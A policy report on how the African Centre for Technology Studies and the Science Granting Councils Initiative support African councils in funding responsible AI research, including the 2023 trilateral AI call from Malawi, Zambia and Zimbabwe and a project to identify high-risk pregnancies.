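# The African Centre for Technology Studies and responsible AI research funding by African science granting councils

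## ACTS, the granting councils and the initiative that links them

Science granting councils are the national public agencies that fund and oversee research in African countries. Some are independent commissions and others are part of a government ministry. Since 2015 a group of mostly foreign funders has supported them through the Science Granting Councils Initiative (SGCI). The only funder to take part throughout is Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a state-owned funder of research in developing countries. SGCI pays organisations to work with the councils, including the African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS), a think tank in Nairobi. Since 2023 ACTS has led a consortium that helps councils hold research competitions. In July 2023 the councils of Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe jointly called for research proposals on artificial intelligence.

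### What a granting council does

According to IDRC's *Science Granting Councils Initiative in sub-Saharan Africa*, councils generally do more than give out research grants. They also set national research priorities, issue research permits, pay for scholarships, advise governments on science policy, manage scientific agreements with other countries and assess what publicly funded research has achieved. The mix differs from country to country. A council with all of these powers can influence an AI project when it picks the topic of a call, when it decides on a permit and when it later assesses what the project achieved.

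Many councils have difficulty using those powers. IDRC names inadequate funding, limited capacity, roles that overlap with those of other agencies, gaps in legislation and weak implementation of research policy. The education scholars Moja and Okunade (2023) are more critical in *African Science Granting Councils*, which draws on earlier studies and on interviews with council staff and board members in Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Zambia. They write that domestic research funding is so inadequate that foreign development agencies have filled the gap, mostly according to their own priorities. They also point to political control. In eight African councils and commissions that the researcher Tracy Bailey studied in 2015, a president, prime minister or minister appointed the chairperson and members. Somewhat more encouragingly, Moja and Okunade's interviews showed that the priorities of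 councils and governments matched more closely than the older literature had suggested.

### ACTS

Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of science and development, founded ACTS in 1988. It is a non-profit intergovernmental body mandated to do policy research, train people and advise governments on how African countries can use science and technology for sustainable development. It has worked with the councils since SGCI began. *Strengthening the Capability of Africa’s Science Granting Councils in Research Management* (2021), a brochure from the Association of African Universities, lists ACTS among the lead "collaborating technical agencies" in the initiative's first two phases. SGCI pays each of these agencies to support the councils in one area, such as research management, gender equality or the use of evidence in policy.

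ACTS's work on AI is more recent and developed in a different part of the organisation, the Digital Economy Programme. ACTS turned that programme into the ACTS AI Institute in January 2025 and launched the institute publicly that July. ACTS's launch announcement, *Africa Marks a Historic Step towards Ethical AI Development*, lists five areas of work: responsible AI solutions, policy and governance, jobs, training, and data science. Winston Ojenge, the institute's head, said its staff were already developing an "Africanized" toolbox for scaling responsible AI. The announcement does not mention the granting councils.

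### SGCI from 2015 to SGCI-3

SGCI grew out of a study of the councils that IDRC commissioned in 2012–14. The UK's Department for International Development, IDRC and South Africa's National Research Foundation launched the initiative in March 2015. Gilbert Nakweya, covering the launch for SciDev.Net, described a five-year programme of US$15 million and reported that officials from the councils of 12 countries attended. *Science Granting Councils Initiative in sub-Saharan Africa (SGCI)*, a profile by UKCDR, which brings together British funders of development research, gives a smaller sum for the first phase, SGCI-1. It lists £7.3 million (about US$11 million at 2015 exchange rates), including £5.4 million from the UK.

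The money went mainly into training, technical support and visits between councils. UKCDR notes that it also helped councils sign nine agreements in groups of two or three. Several councils then ran joint research calls for the first time, and the three-country AI call of 2023 followed that model.

SGCI-2 began in June 2018, more than two years before SGCI-1 ended in September 2020, according to a call for proposals reposted by the agricultural research platform PAEPARD (2022). The Swedish aid agency Sida and the German Research Foundation joined IDRC and the South African foundation as funders. UKCDR counts about £10.3 million in commitments from these four. Sida's share was large. Openaid, the Swedish government's aid database, lists SEK 67.9 million from a single research strategy. That is 74 per cent of the Swedish contribution, which implies a total of about SEK 92 million.

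This money paid for research as well as training. *Collaborative Research in Africa* (Ouko, Ogada and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that ACTS wrote for IDRC, reports 29 joint projects in 12 countries between 2019 and 2023. Twenty involved two countries and nine involved three. Elsewhere the report gives the number of collaborative projects as 41, without explaining the difference. It names agriculture, energy, health and mining as the fields of research.

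AI has a clearer place in a further round of funding. In 2022 IDRC and Norad, the Norwegian aid agency, agreed to four more years of work with up to 17 councils and extended the help with funding and managing research projects to "emerging technologies". This agreement includes the grant to the ACTS-led consortium, which IDRC's *Supporting Africa’s science granting councils to fund and manage research* lists as CAD 8.8 million. The extension probably also explains why sources give different dates for SGCI-2. In 2021 AAU expected it to finish in 2023, whereas IDRC's *Science partnerships at the forefront of Africa’s development* dates it from 2018 to 2025.

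Fifteen countries took part in SGCI-1: five in East Africa (Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda), four in West Africa (Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Senegal) and six in southern Africa (Botswana, Malawi, Mozambique, Namibia, Zambia and Zimbabwe). IDRC's list for the period before SGCI-3 also includes Nigeria, for a total of 16. SGCI-3 has 20 countries, these 16 plus Angola, Sierra Leone, South Africa and Togo.

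The number of councils in the second phase is less clear than this suggests. Norad's *Research* gives 17, as does IDRC in its account of the initiative's first ten years. Moja and Okunade also count 17, by adding Sierra Leone and Cameroon to the original 15, but Cameroon is not in SGCI-3. The uncertainty may be partly because some councils were still being set up. One SGCI project of CAD 1 million covered six West African countries, including Nigeria and Sierra Leone. IDRC described its purpose as strengthening funding agencies and helping to plan one where a country had none.

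The third phase runs from 2026 to 2030. IDRC's *Building stronger science systems* reports that IDRC, the Norwegian government, the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) and the health research charity Wellcome announced CAD 50 million for it ahead of the African Union summit of February 2026. Sida is not among these funders. The money is to support the African Union's science, technology and innovation strategy to 2034 (STISA-2034), and the 20 councils are to co-fund projects in addition to this money.

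The initiative has relied heavily on donors, which raises the question of how much control passes to the councils. Moja and Okunade wrote that South Africa's foundation was the only African contributor to the platform, though IDRC and UKCDR say that participating councils also put in resources. Moja and Okunade also report criticism that SGCI had failed to secure stable national funding for the councils, but concede that it was not set up to do so.

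SGCI-3 gives the councils more formal say. At a forum in Accra in September 2025 they agreed to form an SGCI Alliance under their own leadership, and a committee of seven councils now steers the plans for training. IDRC's *The Science Granting Councils Initiative (SGCI) in sub-Saharan Africa call for proposals* (2026) sought an organisation to coordinate that training for up to CAD 500,000. The committee scores the bids jointly with the programme's management team, but IDRC, which manages the phase for the funders, then assesses the winner's finances and signs the grant agreement, and it may decline to fund the project.

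By the autumn of 2026 the phase was moving from planning to implementation. *From research grants to economic value* (Minja, 2026) reported on the initiative's forum, held in Windhoek, Namibia, from 28 September to 2 October. Amos Nungu, who heads Tanzania's council and leads capacity strengthening in SGCI-3, told delegates that councils needed to be able to align their procedures and manage joint investments.

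### Responsible AI and the separate AI4D programme

In this context, the term "responsible AI" comes from a different programme, Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D). IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* defines AI as responsible when the people who design, build and deploy a system make it "safe, inclusive, rights-based and sustainable". The risks that concern IDRC are bias and inequality, harm to women's position, lost jobs and oppressive surveillance. Because the definition covers the whole life of a system, a project could follow sound research ethics and still fall short once a ministry or company used its product. The definition is also very general, so a reviewer would need more specific questions to tell whether a proposed project met it.

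AI4D began in Africa in 2020 as a five-year, CAD 20 million partnership between IDRC and Sida. It paid for policy research hubs, three university AI laboratories and nearly 100 local innovations. In 2024 IDRC and FCDO started a successor of more than CAD 100 million, which also covers parts of Asia and the Pacific and is due to run until 2029. The successor has at least twice the international funding announced for SGCI-3, and it covers a wider region and funds only AI.

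The two programmes share some funders, which makes them easy to mistake for one another.

| Funder | SGCI-1 | SGCI-2 | SGCI-3 | AI4D Africa, 2020–2025 | AI4D, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDRC (Canada) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| UK aid ministry (FCDO and its predecessor) | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| National Research Foundation (South Africa) | yes | yes | related activities | – | – |
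| Sida (Sweden) | – | yes | – | yes | – |
| German Research Foundation | – | yes | related activities | – | – |
| Norway | – | from 2022 | yes | – | – |
| Wellcome | – | – | yes | – | – |

They also advertise each other's opportunities. AI4D's *Advancing Africa's STI Priorities* announces SGCI's 2026 research call, although the money comes from SGCI's funders and the councils.

ACTS receives money from both programmes. Its 2023 brochure lists its IDRC-funded support for granting councils under a programme on science, technology and society (ACTS, 2023). The brochure lists an AI4D scholarship project, funded by IDRC and Sida, under the Digital Economy Programme, which later became the AI Institute. AI4D also funds LEPSAI, ACTS's laboratory on the ethics and scaling of responsible AI. A toolkit or course from the AI side of ACTS is therefore not evidence of work with the councils unless a council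 took part in it.

### Funding AI research and using AI to manage grants

A council can pay researchers to study or build AI, and it can also use AI to handle grant applications. The two activities call for different safeguards.

If a council funds a team to build a phone app that spots crop disease, the researchers design the system, and farmers are the ones harmed if it is wrong. The council can influence the project through the wording of the call, the review criteria and the contract terms, without using any AI itself. If the council instead buys AI software to rank proposals, it becomes the user of the system. Applicants then face the risk of biased scoring or a leak of their unpublished ideas, even if their proposed research doesn't involve AI.

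Funding AI research is the better documented of the two under SGCI. IDRC's *Management of research and innovation funds by Research Council Zimbabwe* describes a grant of CAD 584,700 that lets the Zimbabwean council run calls in four fields, one of them AI. The 2026 call has a stream for AI and digital technologies. Its aims, according to ICTworks' *Apply Now* (2026), include AI tools for agriculture, health, the environment and education, wider use of AI in scientific research, and training in AI skills. The University of Malawi's *SGCI–STISA 2034 Multilateral Research Call* states that each country pays only for the streams its own council has committed to.

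In grant administration, SGCI has mostly supported ordinary digitisation, such as websites that collect applications and store reviewers' names, which need not use any AI. Uganda's council agreed with the Association of African Universities to develop online grant management systems for other councils that wanted them (Mwesigwa, 2025, *AAU-UNCST Support to the Digitalization of Grants Management Systems*). In *Advancing National Research Priorities through Strategic Funding*, Ouko, Ogada and colleagues (2026) credit Rwanda's own system with better allocation and monitoring of funds.

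SGCI-3 includes plans to use AI for managing grants. IDRC's 2026 call for a training coordinator lists "Artificial intelligence (AI) and digital tools for research management" among the areas where councils are to build skills. The call does not say that any council already uses such tools.

The Global Research Council, a voluntary association of research funders, sets out international principles for this kind of use in *Research Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The statement recommends that humans make the final decision on every proposal and that AI systems only support them. Funders should state which staff may use AI, when and where, and should not train systems on proposals without the authors' clear consent. The statement does not bind the association's participants. It covers how to run a funding agency and gives councils no criteria for judging whether an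 AI project seeking funding is responsible.

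## How ACTS helps a council run a research competition

The Research and Innovation Management (RIM) project, which ACTS leads, began in July 2023. It helps councils run research competitions, contract with the winners and monitor their progress. ACTS's main partners in the project are the Association of African Universities, based in Ghana, and Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar, Senegal.

### The 2022 call and the grant

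SGCI advertised the work in the summer of 2022. Research to Action's *Call for proposals to support Africa’s Science Granting Councils* (2022) gives a budget of about CAD 8.2 million for roughly 34 months. The grants website fundsforNGOs listed 16 eligible countries.

IDRC chose the ACTS-led consortium through a competition. The grant, CAD 8.8 million over 34 months, is slightly larger than the advertised budget. The summary in IDRC's *Supporting Africa’s science granting councils to fund and manage research and innovation* gives CAD 8.2 million and 33 months, and may predate the final budget. IDRC lists the University of Johannesburg as a member of the consortium, but ACTS leaves it out of its own descriptions.

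It is unclear which donor provided the money alongside IDRC. The 2022 call named the UK's FCDO, but IDRC describes the project as part of its agreement with Norad. In their synthesis of cross-border research, Ouko and colleagues label the RIM project "IDRC-FCDO".

The grant covers three fields that the councils had prioritised: industrialisation and manufacturing, sustainable economies and societies, and emerging technologies. AI fits best under the third.

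Thirty-four months from July 2023 would take the programme to about the end of April 2026. *Annual Report 2025* (Onyango, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) includes it among ACTS's active projects in December 2025 but not in the list for 2026. It has therefore probably ended, although IDRC's project page still lists it as active.

### Who decides at each step

From March 2017 to February 2020, ACTS led an earlier consortium that helped 15 councils work with one another and with private companies. ACTS says the resulting agreements between councils led to five research calls. Through the RIM project, councils can try out tools, templates and guidelines from SGCI's earlier phases.

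ACTS's *Supporting Science Granting Councils to Fund and Manage Research and Innovation Projects* sets out who does what, in almost the same words as the 2022 call. The process starts with a draft research framework that SGCI wrote to guide project selection. It favours gender equality, partnerships with companies, and research with economic or social uses. The consortium works with each council to adapt the framework to national needs.

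The council then prepares its call for proposals. ACTS can help write the call and the guidelines for reviewers, and organise workshops where applicants develop their proposals. When ACTS announced the programme in *A new research initiative for Science Granting Councils*, several councils had already advertised their calls and others were still drafting theirs.

Councils typically organise the panels that review the proposals. They also send the award letters to successful applicants.

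ACTS has more control at the next step, contracting. The consortium draws up and issues the contract, and the researcher's side, the council and the collaborating technical agency (ACTS in this programme) all sign it. An award letter alone therefore does not complete a grant. ACTS does not explain what happens if it objects to a project that a council has selected, or whether the money reaches researchers through the council. Without these details, it is unclear how much independence the council has in practice.

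Once research begins, the researchers send progress reports primarily to the council. The council and the consortium jointly review the reports and research outputs. ACTS then helps combine the results of different projects and turn them into journal articles, books and policy briefs, and it supports symposia where the researchers can present their work.

ACTS describes the councils as "at the driver's seat", with the consortium in a supporting role. This fairly describes how topics and winners are meant to be chosen. But a council with few staff might adopt ACTS's draft call or review guidelines with little change, which would give ACTS more influence than the formal division of tasks suggests. The contract matters particularly for AI research, because a council could use it to make expectations about data protection or testing binding.

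Zimbabwe's council also has its own IDRC grant and is directly responsible for managing the research funds under that grant. IDRC lists public bodies in Malawi, Botswana and Tanzania as the council's partners for 33 months.

### Training, reviewers and policy meetings

ACTS helps applicants mainly through proposal workshops. For council staff, it held a project workshop in Senegal, and in 2025 it set up a help desk for councils filling gaps in their data. Onyango and colleagues also report the online launch of a Research and Innovation Management Network and a meeting with Tanzania's council on bringing research to market. They do not say how many council staff took part or what the councils did differently afterwards.

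ACTS also gives councils access to its database of reviewers in emerging technologies. This could be useful for an AI call in a country with few specialists, where the people best able to judge a proposal may work with the applicants or compete with them. Using the database is optional, but a council that uses it gives ACTS some influence over who assesses the proposals, even when the council runs the panel. ACTS does not report which councils have used the database.

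A separate project, the Convening Fund, pays for councils to hold meetings on science policy. According to ACTS's *Fund to support STI policy engagement in Africa*, councils apply through a call for expressions of interest and choose the theme and format of their meetings. Each council then writes up recommendations and an action plan, which ACTS publishes on the SGCI website. ACTS also planned four online workshops over two years for councils to compare experiences. One purpose of the fund is to help councils argue for more research money from their own governments.

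ACTS still had the fund on its project list for 2026. Its 2025 meetings, held through the fund and other channels, covered public-private partnerships, bringing technology to market, clean energy and the circular economy. ACTS does not mention AI among these themes.

### Projects and money

The fullest account of the programme's results is ACTS's own *Creating a transformative research-innovation paradigm for sustainability in Africa*, which reports that 17 councils had selected 79 projects. It does not give the number of calls the councils held. Its breakdown lists 66 national projects, nine involving two countries and six involving three, which add up to 81 rather than 79.

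Agriculture and emerging technologies were the most popular fields. Emerging technologies accounted for 20 projects, about a quarter of the total, but ACTS doesn't say how many of these involved AI.

ACTS paid out about US$1.25 million to support projects in 2023 and US$1.01 million in 2024. Over the two years, this averaged roughly US$28,600 for each of the 79 projects and made up a little over a third of the total budget, which ACTS's figures imply was about US$6.2 million. Some of the rest may have gone to later instalments. ACTS does not say how much it set aside for research and how much for training, travel and its own costs.

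Twenty-three projects were partnerships between public bodies and private organisations. ACTS counts non-governmental organisations and farmers' associations, as well as companies, as private organisations. Nine of the partnerships were still developing an idea, eight had reached testing and six had reached "adoption and uptake". ACTS does not say how many people or businesses were using the results of those six.

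### The target for projects led by women

ACTS set a target for women to lead at least 30 per cent of the funded projects. It also wanted researchers to consider gender and inclusion when they designed studies, collected data and decided who should benefit. The programme was to give particular attention to early-career academics and to disadvantaged parts of the economy, such as informal businesses.

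One programme objective covers gender equality, inclusion and "ethical considerations". ACTS's description gives no target or further detail for the ethical considerations, so it offers a council little help in deciding what an ethical AI project would involve.

ACTS's account of the 79 projects does not include the number led by women, so it is impossible to tell whether the programme met its target. The closest available figure is for earlier work, in which women led 19 of 74 projects, or 26 per cent, in 12 countries between 2020 and 2023 (Ouko, Ogada and colleagues, 2026, *Gender Equality and Inclusion in Research and Innovation Projects*). The councils in those countries had adopted quite different rules.

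| Council's country | Measure to include women | Projects led by women, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe | Scoring that favours gender balance | 5 of 15 |
| Namibia | Separate programme for women innovators | 3 of 5 |
| Uganda | Extra points for women leaders | 2 |
| Burkina Faso | Preference for women when proposals are equally good | 2 |
| Rwanda | Women must make up 30% of each team | 1 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | At least one woman in each team | 1 |
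| Botswana | Women's participation among three main review priorities | none listed |
| Zambia | Separate call on gender in science | none listed |

Rules about who is on a team do not necessarily change who leads it. Rwanda's council rejected any proposal that fell short of its quota, and women made up 38 per cent of research teams on average, but only one of its projects was led by a woman. Ouko and colleagues credit the councils' measures with increasing women's participation and leadership, but they give no comparable figures from before the measures were introduced, and the numbers for most countries are very small. They also found no measures to include researchers with disabilities.

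The 30 per cent target may not have been very demanding. Research Professional News' *Equality-promoting funding policies “still in their infancy”, review finds* reports that men received 62.8 per cent of research awards from 15 councils. Women therefore received up to 37 per cent, though these awards may not be comparable with the projects ACTS supports. Men also often received larger grants, which a target based on the number of projects would not measure.

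Attracting applicants is also difficult. One administrator recalled a scheme for women that drew a single application, and a representative of a Kenyan funding body said applicants included women because they felt this was necessary to win the grant.

South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC) also works with councils on this problem, leading a separate SGCI project on gender and inclusion. HSRC's *Gender equality and inclusivity in African research funding systems* describes how 12 councils used German and South African funding to carry out their own initiatives in 2023–2025. Even if the share of projects led by women rose during those years, it would be hard to attribute the change to ACTS alone.

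### Evaluations and the debate about economic value

No independent evaluation of the ACTS-led programme appears to be public. IDRC's *External evaluation of the Science Granting Councils Initiative in sub-Saharan Africa* (2023) covers SGCI as a whole. It dates from January 2023, six months before the programme started, so it cannot show how well ACTS ran these competitions. It draws on 56 interviews and on case studies of councils in Uganda, Malawi, Botswana, Rwanda, Burkina Faso and Senegal, and its recommendations were meant to improve SGCI over the following three years.

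ACTS's syntheses from March 2026 also cover earlier projects. ACTS had supported the councils during those years, so it had an interest in a favourable assessment. Even so, Ouko and colleagues acknowledge that most of the innovations remained at an early stage, that few reached the market and that councils needed better ways to monitor long-term results. They also report that Malawi secured more than 450 million kwacha in government research grants and that Rwanda raised over 1 billion francs for research and innovation.

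Researchers on joint projects also had to deal with different national regulations, slow ethics approvals and language barriers. Ouko and colleagues found that signed agreements with clear roles made coordination easier. These lessons are relevant to AI projects that share data across borders, although AI was not one of the study's main fields.

By February 2026, IDRC's assessment of the councils was mixed. It credited SGCI's first two phases with improvements in digital grant systems, peer review, open science and gender equality. But it also wrote that important capacity gaps remain and "in many cases, have widened", particularly among newer councils and those with fewer resources. IDRC published no measurements with this statement, and made it in a call for a training coordinator, where it had reason to emphasise what was still missing. The gaps could also have widened even if every council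 made some progress, because stronger councils may have improved faster than weaker ones, so the statement does not show that ACTS's support failed.

Much of the discussion at the SGCI forum in Windhoek in the autumn of 2026 was about whether councils could turn public research money into new technologies, businesses, better public services and higher productivity, Minja reported in October. Namibia's prime minister, Tjitunga Ngurare, asked why African governments hired consultants from elsewhere when they had expertise on the continent. Dickson Andala of Kenya spoke about joint research calls and better ways to get findings to the people who could use them.

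The forum also discussed co-investment, in which councils help pay for research alongside foreign funders. Under the ACTS-led programme, councils had committed at least US$740,909, or 12 per cent of the total budget. According to ACTS, most had originally promised 10 per cent.

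## The AI research calls and the projects they funded

The clearest case of ACTS supporting council-funded AI research is the trilateral call. The councils of Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe opened it on 13 July 2023, offering grants for research on AI in agriculture and health care. ACTS has since described one project that fits the call's terms, a system for identifying high-risk pregnancies, but its account includes no figures on how well the system works.

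### What the trilateral call asked for

Malawi's council, the National Commission for Science and Technology (NCST), published the full terms. According to NCST's *Request for Collaborative Research Fund Proposals* (2023), ACTS funded the call and the three councils administered it jointly. The money came from donors, which ACTS names as IDRC and the UK's FCDO in its list of projects for 2022–2026.

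Each project had to apply AI to either health or agriculture. The suggested topics included precision farming, crop yields, medical imaging and drug discovery, and applicants could propose others. The councils excluded basic and purely theoretical research. They gave priority to projects likely to have a large effect at the grassroots, at reasonable cost, before the grant ended.

A team needed one principal investigator in each of the three countries, and the three investigators shared responsibility for the project. Each had to have worked for at least a year at a local, publicly funded institution and published research on AI in the call's fields. Companies and non-profit organisations could take part only alongside public institutions. These rules favoured established academics, and there may not have been many with AI publications in the three countries. The councils told investigators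 to include women and early-career researchers in their teams, and strongly encouraged proposals led by women.

The councils first checked that applications were complete. A panel of scientists with experience in AI, drawn from the three countries and the wider region, then reviewed them. According to NCST's grants website, these reviews were remote. A Joint Research Management Committee reviewed the applications again, and the councils' boards approved the winners.

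NCST states that the three councils' decisions were final, which suggests that ACTS could not overrule their choice of projects. ACTS shared responsibility for monitoring the projects afterwards. NCST does not say who sat on the joint committee, so it is unclear whether ACTS was represented.

### The budget and the timetable

The councils limited the share of the budget that a team could spend on each type of cost. For a budget of US$45,000, the limits are as follows.

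| Type of cost | Share of budget | Amount (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 65% | 29,250 |
| Equipment | 15% | 6,750 |
| Personnel | 8% | 3,600 |
| Knowledge sharing and research uptake | 5% | 2,250 |
| Travel and subsistence | 2% | 900 |
| Workshops | 2% | 900 |
| Other goods and services | 2% | 900 |
| Matching support | 1% | 450 |

It is unclear how much a whole project could receive. The limit was the local equivalent of US$45,000 "for the research team in Malawi and Zambia", and US$45,000 in Zimbabwe. The councils wanted a separate budget for each country, so this most likely means US$45,000 for each of three teams, or US$135,000 per project. But the wording could also mean that Malawi and Zambia shared one allowance, for a total of US$90,000.

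Even on the more generous reading, teams had little money for staff or travel. The grant paid only for hours spent on tasks such as laboratory work and interviews, not for salaries. A PhD student on the team could receive support only while collecting data. Each national team had US$900 for travel over the whole three-country project.

A team had no separate allowance for computing, data labelling or outside testing of its model. It could probably have charged these to research costs, but the same US$29,250 also had to cover materials and fieldwork. Any money spent on outside testing would therefore have left less for building the system.

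The dates are inconsistent too. NCST gives a maximum of 19 months, from 2 October 2023 to 31 July 2025, but those dates are almost 22 months apart. Elsewhere it calls the same period two years. The councils' boards were due to choose the winners by 31 August, but reviewers had until 15 September to assess the proposals.

NCST gave applicants about a month, until 14 August. The Zambian council's version of the call, NSTC's *Request for Collaborative Research Fund Proposals*, has a closing date of 28 August, perhaps because the councils extended the deadline.

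The most serious problem with the timetable was how little time it left for ethics approval. The councils planned to notify winners from 21 September and make the first payments on 28 and 29 September. If a project involved human participants or animals, the investigator in each country needed approval from a designated ethics committee before receiving any money. Three committees would have had to finish their reviews within about a week unless the team had applied in advance.

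Such speed seems unlikely, given the slow approvals in earlier cross-border projects. Ouko and colleagues recommended that IDRC help align ethical and regulatory standards across each region. Neither ACTS nor the councils appear to have published the dates the AI teams got their approvals or money.

### Research ethics and responsible AI

The councils made payment depend on ethics approval, which gave them leverage. They also promised to inspect approved projects in the field to check that researchers were following the ethical rules. Applicants had to explain how they would protect participants' privacy and dignity, obtain informed consent, keep personal information confidential, and store, secure and share data.

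The rules on gender are less consistent. Every proposal had to show how the project would address gender equality and inclusion, but the "Gender, ethics and sustainability" section of the proposal form contains no question about gender.

NCST never uses the term "responsible AI" in the call. Applicants did not have to check whether their data left out or misrepresented particular groups, report how often their model was wrong, or plan for harm once people started using it. NCST asked them on the form to list risks and ways to reduce them, but only risks that arise during the research.

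The councils seem to have adapted a general research form without much thought for AI. The form refers applicants to a section on innovation systems that does not exist, and it identifies the eventual users of the findings as "the private sector". But the users of a medical AI system would often be nurses in public clinics, and their patients would be most exposed to its mistakes.

Another weakness of the call is that its ethics and consent requirements do not clearly cover existing records. The councils required ethics approval for work with "human participants" and a consent plan from teams that would "collect" personal information. A team training a model on existing clinic records might argue that it was doing neither, though an ethics committee could well disagree.

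There is a reasonable case for relying on general research ethics in a programme like this. The grants were small, and many projects would probably never get beyond a prototype. Ethics committees already know how to assess consent and privacy, whereas a separate AI review would need specialists who are hard to find. The review panel had AI expertise, so it could have questioned weak data or poor testing during its ordinary scientific assessment. Health authorities could examine any prototype that later became a medical product.

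The main objection is that consent protects the people whose data a team uses but does little for the people the system later makes predictions about. The Mozilla Foundation's *Addressing AI Bias in Maternal Healthcare in Southern Africa* (2024) reports on a study by Min'enhle Ncube of the University of Cape Town, who examined the datasets behind DawaMom, a maternal health app used in Zambia and other southern African countries. Ncube warns that AI for maternal health can repeat biases when its data do not reflect local practices and knowledge. That could happen even if every woman in the dataset had consented.

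This objection is stronger because the councils wanted grassroots results during the grant period, so they could not assume that someone else would check a system before people used it. Final reports were due on 28 August 2025, four weeks after the projects were meant to end, which left little time for problems in everyday use to appear.

General research ethics would probably have been enough for a prototype that sorts grain, but it was not enough for a system that advises a midwife. The councils could have closed much of this gap by asking health applicants who was missing from their data and how often the model failed for different groups of patients. The councils' AI reviewers could have judged the answers without a new committee.

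### The project on high-risk pregnancies

Only one project that appears to come from the trilateral call has a detailed public description. *Stories of Change*, an undated article by Odongo on ACTS's website, describes how an epidemiologist from Zambia, a midwife from Malawi and a data scientist from Zimbabwe developed AI to identify dangerous pregnancies. The article credits SGCI and the RIM project but does not mention the call. However, the three countries, the subject and the team of one researcher from each country all match the call's terms.

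The system is meant to catch conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A woman with either may seem well at first. Rural clinics often lack the equipment to detect such conditions early and keep patients' histories in paper ledgers that are easily damaged.

The researchers digitised years of handwritten records and collected new data from hospitals. They used thousands of records to build a machine-learning model that estimates whether a pregnancy is high-risk. Nurses and clinicians tried out the algorithms on busy wards, and policy specialists worked to fit the system to national health regulations. Odongo also mentions a "robotic system" for predicting risks to unborn children and infants, but does not explain what the robot does.

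A midwife using the system enters a woman's details on a tablet, which may then display a warning such as "High Risk for Sepsis". In Odongo's example, the midwife gives antibiotics before the woman develops a fever, and the woman recovers. The example shows how the system should work, but Odongo does not present it as a documented case.

It is also hard to tell how far the system has progressed. Odongo sometimes writes as if rural clinics already use it and it can detect complications weeks in advance, but elsewhere describes its benefits as still to come. The article does not name the researchers, their institutions or the hospitals, and gives no error rates or patient numbers. It also does not compare women's health with and without the system, so no published evidence supports its claim that the project is a "life-saving reality".

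Such figures are not unusual for these systems. The Ifakara Health Institute, a Tanzanian research organisation, reports that another pregnancy-risk model was right in 90.1 per cent of cases and identified every high-risk patient in the data used to check it. If the model sorts women only into high and low risk, all its mistakes were false alarms, affecting about one woman in ten. The institute acknowledges that the model flags some women who never develop complications, but argues that this is better than missing women in danger.

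A clinic would need the same information about the three-country system. A missed case could falsely reassure a midwife, while a false alarm could lead to unnecessary antibiotics or a long journey to hospital. Results for each country would also matter. Odongo quotes 2020 figures of 381 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in Malawi, 357 in Zimbabwe and 135 in Zambia. A model that estimates risk well across the three countries combined could still overestimate it in one and underestimate it in another.

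Involving nurses and policy specialists went somewhat beyond what the call required. However, Odongo does not discuss biased data, how the researchers handled consent for the old records, or who will maintain the system and deal with its mistakes now that the grant period is over.

### Other AI projects and calls

ACTS and the three councils do not appear to have published a list of the call's winners, although NCST told applicants that their project summaries would appear on the websites of SGCI and partner institutions. ACTS counts six three-country projects in all of RIM. If that figure is complete, the trilateral call funded no more than six, and perhaps only the one on pregnancy.

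Other councils may have funded AI research with ACTS's support, perhaps among the RIM project's awards in emerging technologies. An early update in ACTS's *Foresight Africa blog* reported that 11 councils had launched calls and four had identified projects to fund, but did not give the calls' subjects.

The missing projects do not appear in ACTS's reports on its AI4D work. *Transforming Africa’s Agriculture through artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2023) describes early warnings of locust invasions, detection of stress in tomato plants in Benin and a tool for controlling toxic moulds on grain in Tanzania. The researchers held scholarships from AI4D. The document also includes a notice about ACTS's programme for the councils, but there is no sign that a council chose or funded the research.

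ACTS's March 2026 syntheses don't fill the gap either, because they cover earlier projects. They do show that responsible AI was a familiar term in this setting. Ouko and colleagues mention it, along with data privacy, among the ethical issues gaining attention in African countries' research priorities.

Councils have also supported AI research without any apparent help from ACTS. In Malawi, NCST is a partner in a University of Malawi project on small-scale food processing, which iAfrica reported on after its launch in December 2025. The project's leader, Dackson Masiyano, plans to use cameras and AI to inspect grain, and sensors to monitor machinery. One aim is to reduce the risk from aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce on crops. The researchers planned to do most of the work in 2026.

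Zimbabwe's council may have funded further AI projects through its own IDRC grant, but IDRC does not name any.

In early 2025, Kenya's National Research Fund held a competition for AI projects on preserving cultural heritage. Kisii University's *The application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Cultural Heritage NRF001/2025* (2025) gives a budget of 15 million Kenyan shillings for five projects, or up to 3 million (about US$23,000) each. Applicants could propose work on endangered languages, oral histories and digital archives. The announcement does not mention ACTS, so the competition is included here as a comparison with the ACTS-led programme, not as a result of it.

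Kenya's call tied ethics more closely to the subject of the research than the trilateral call did. Its topics included ethical and cultural sensitivity and the management of intellectual property rights, which both matter when a team feeds a community's stories or songs into an AI system. But projects on other topics would not necessarily have had to address these issues, so listing them as topics does not replace conditions that apply to every grant.

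*Enhancing Africa's agriculture and food systems through responsible and gender inclusive AI*, by Ozor, Nwakaire and colleagues, examines small farming projects as examples of responsible AI. A network outside the councils funded the projects in eight African countries. The case studies include systems for detecting pests and diseases in cashew, maize, tomato and cassava. ACTS and the councils could publish a similar account of the projects they have funded.

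### The 2026 multilateral call

SGCI opened a much larger competition on 3 July 2026, with AI and digital technologies as one of its five streams. Teams apply directly to IDRC, and IDRC's *Supporting STISA 2034* does not name ACTS as a funder or administrator. ACTS had an earlier IDRC contract, worth US$79,019, to help align the councils' work with STISA-2034. That work may have influenced the councils' thinking, but it did not include choosing the competition's winners.

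Each member of a consortium can request between CAD 50,000 and CAD 300,000. The US$45,000 limit in the trilateral call was worth about CAD 60,000 in July 2023, so an institution can now request up to five times as much. IDRC requires a lead organisation and two to four partners, so a consortium of five could in principle seek up to CAD 1.5 million. However, the University of Cape Town's *Call for applications* notes that individual countries may set lower limits. Projects can last up to three years.

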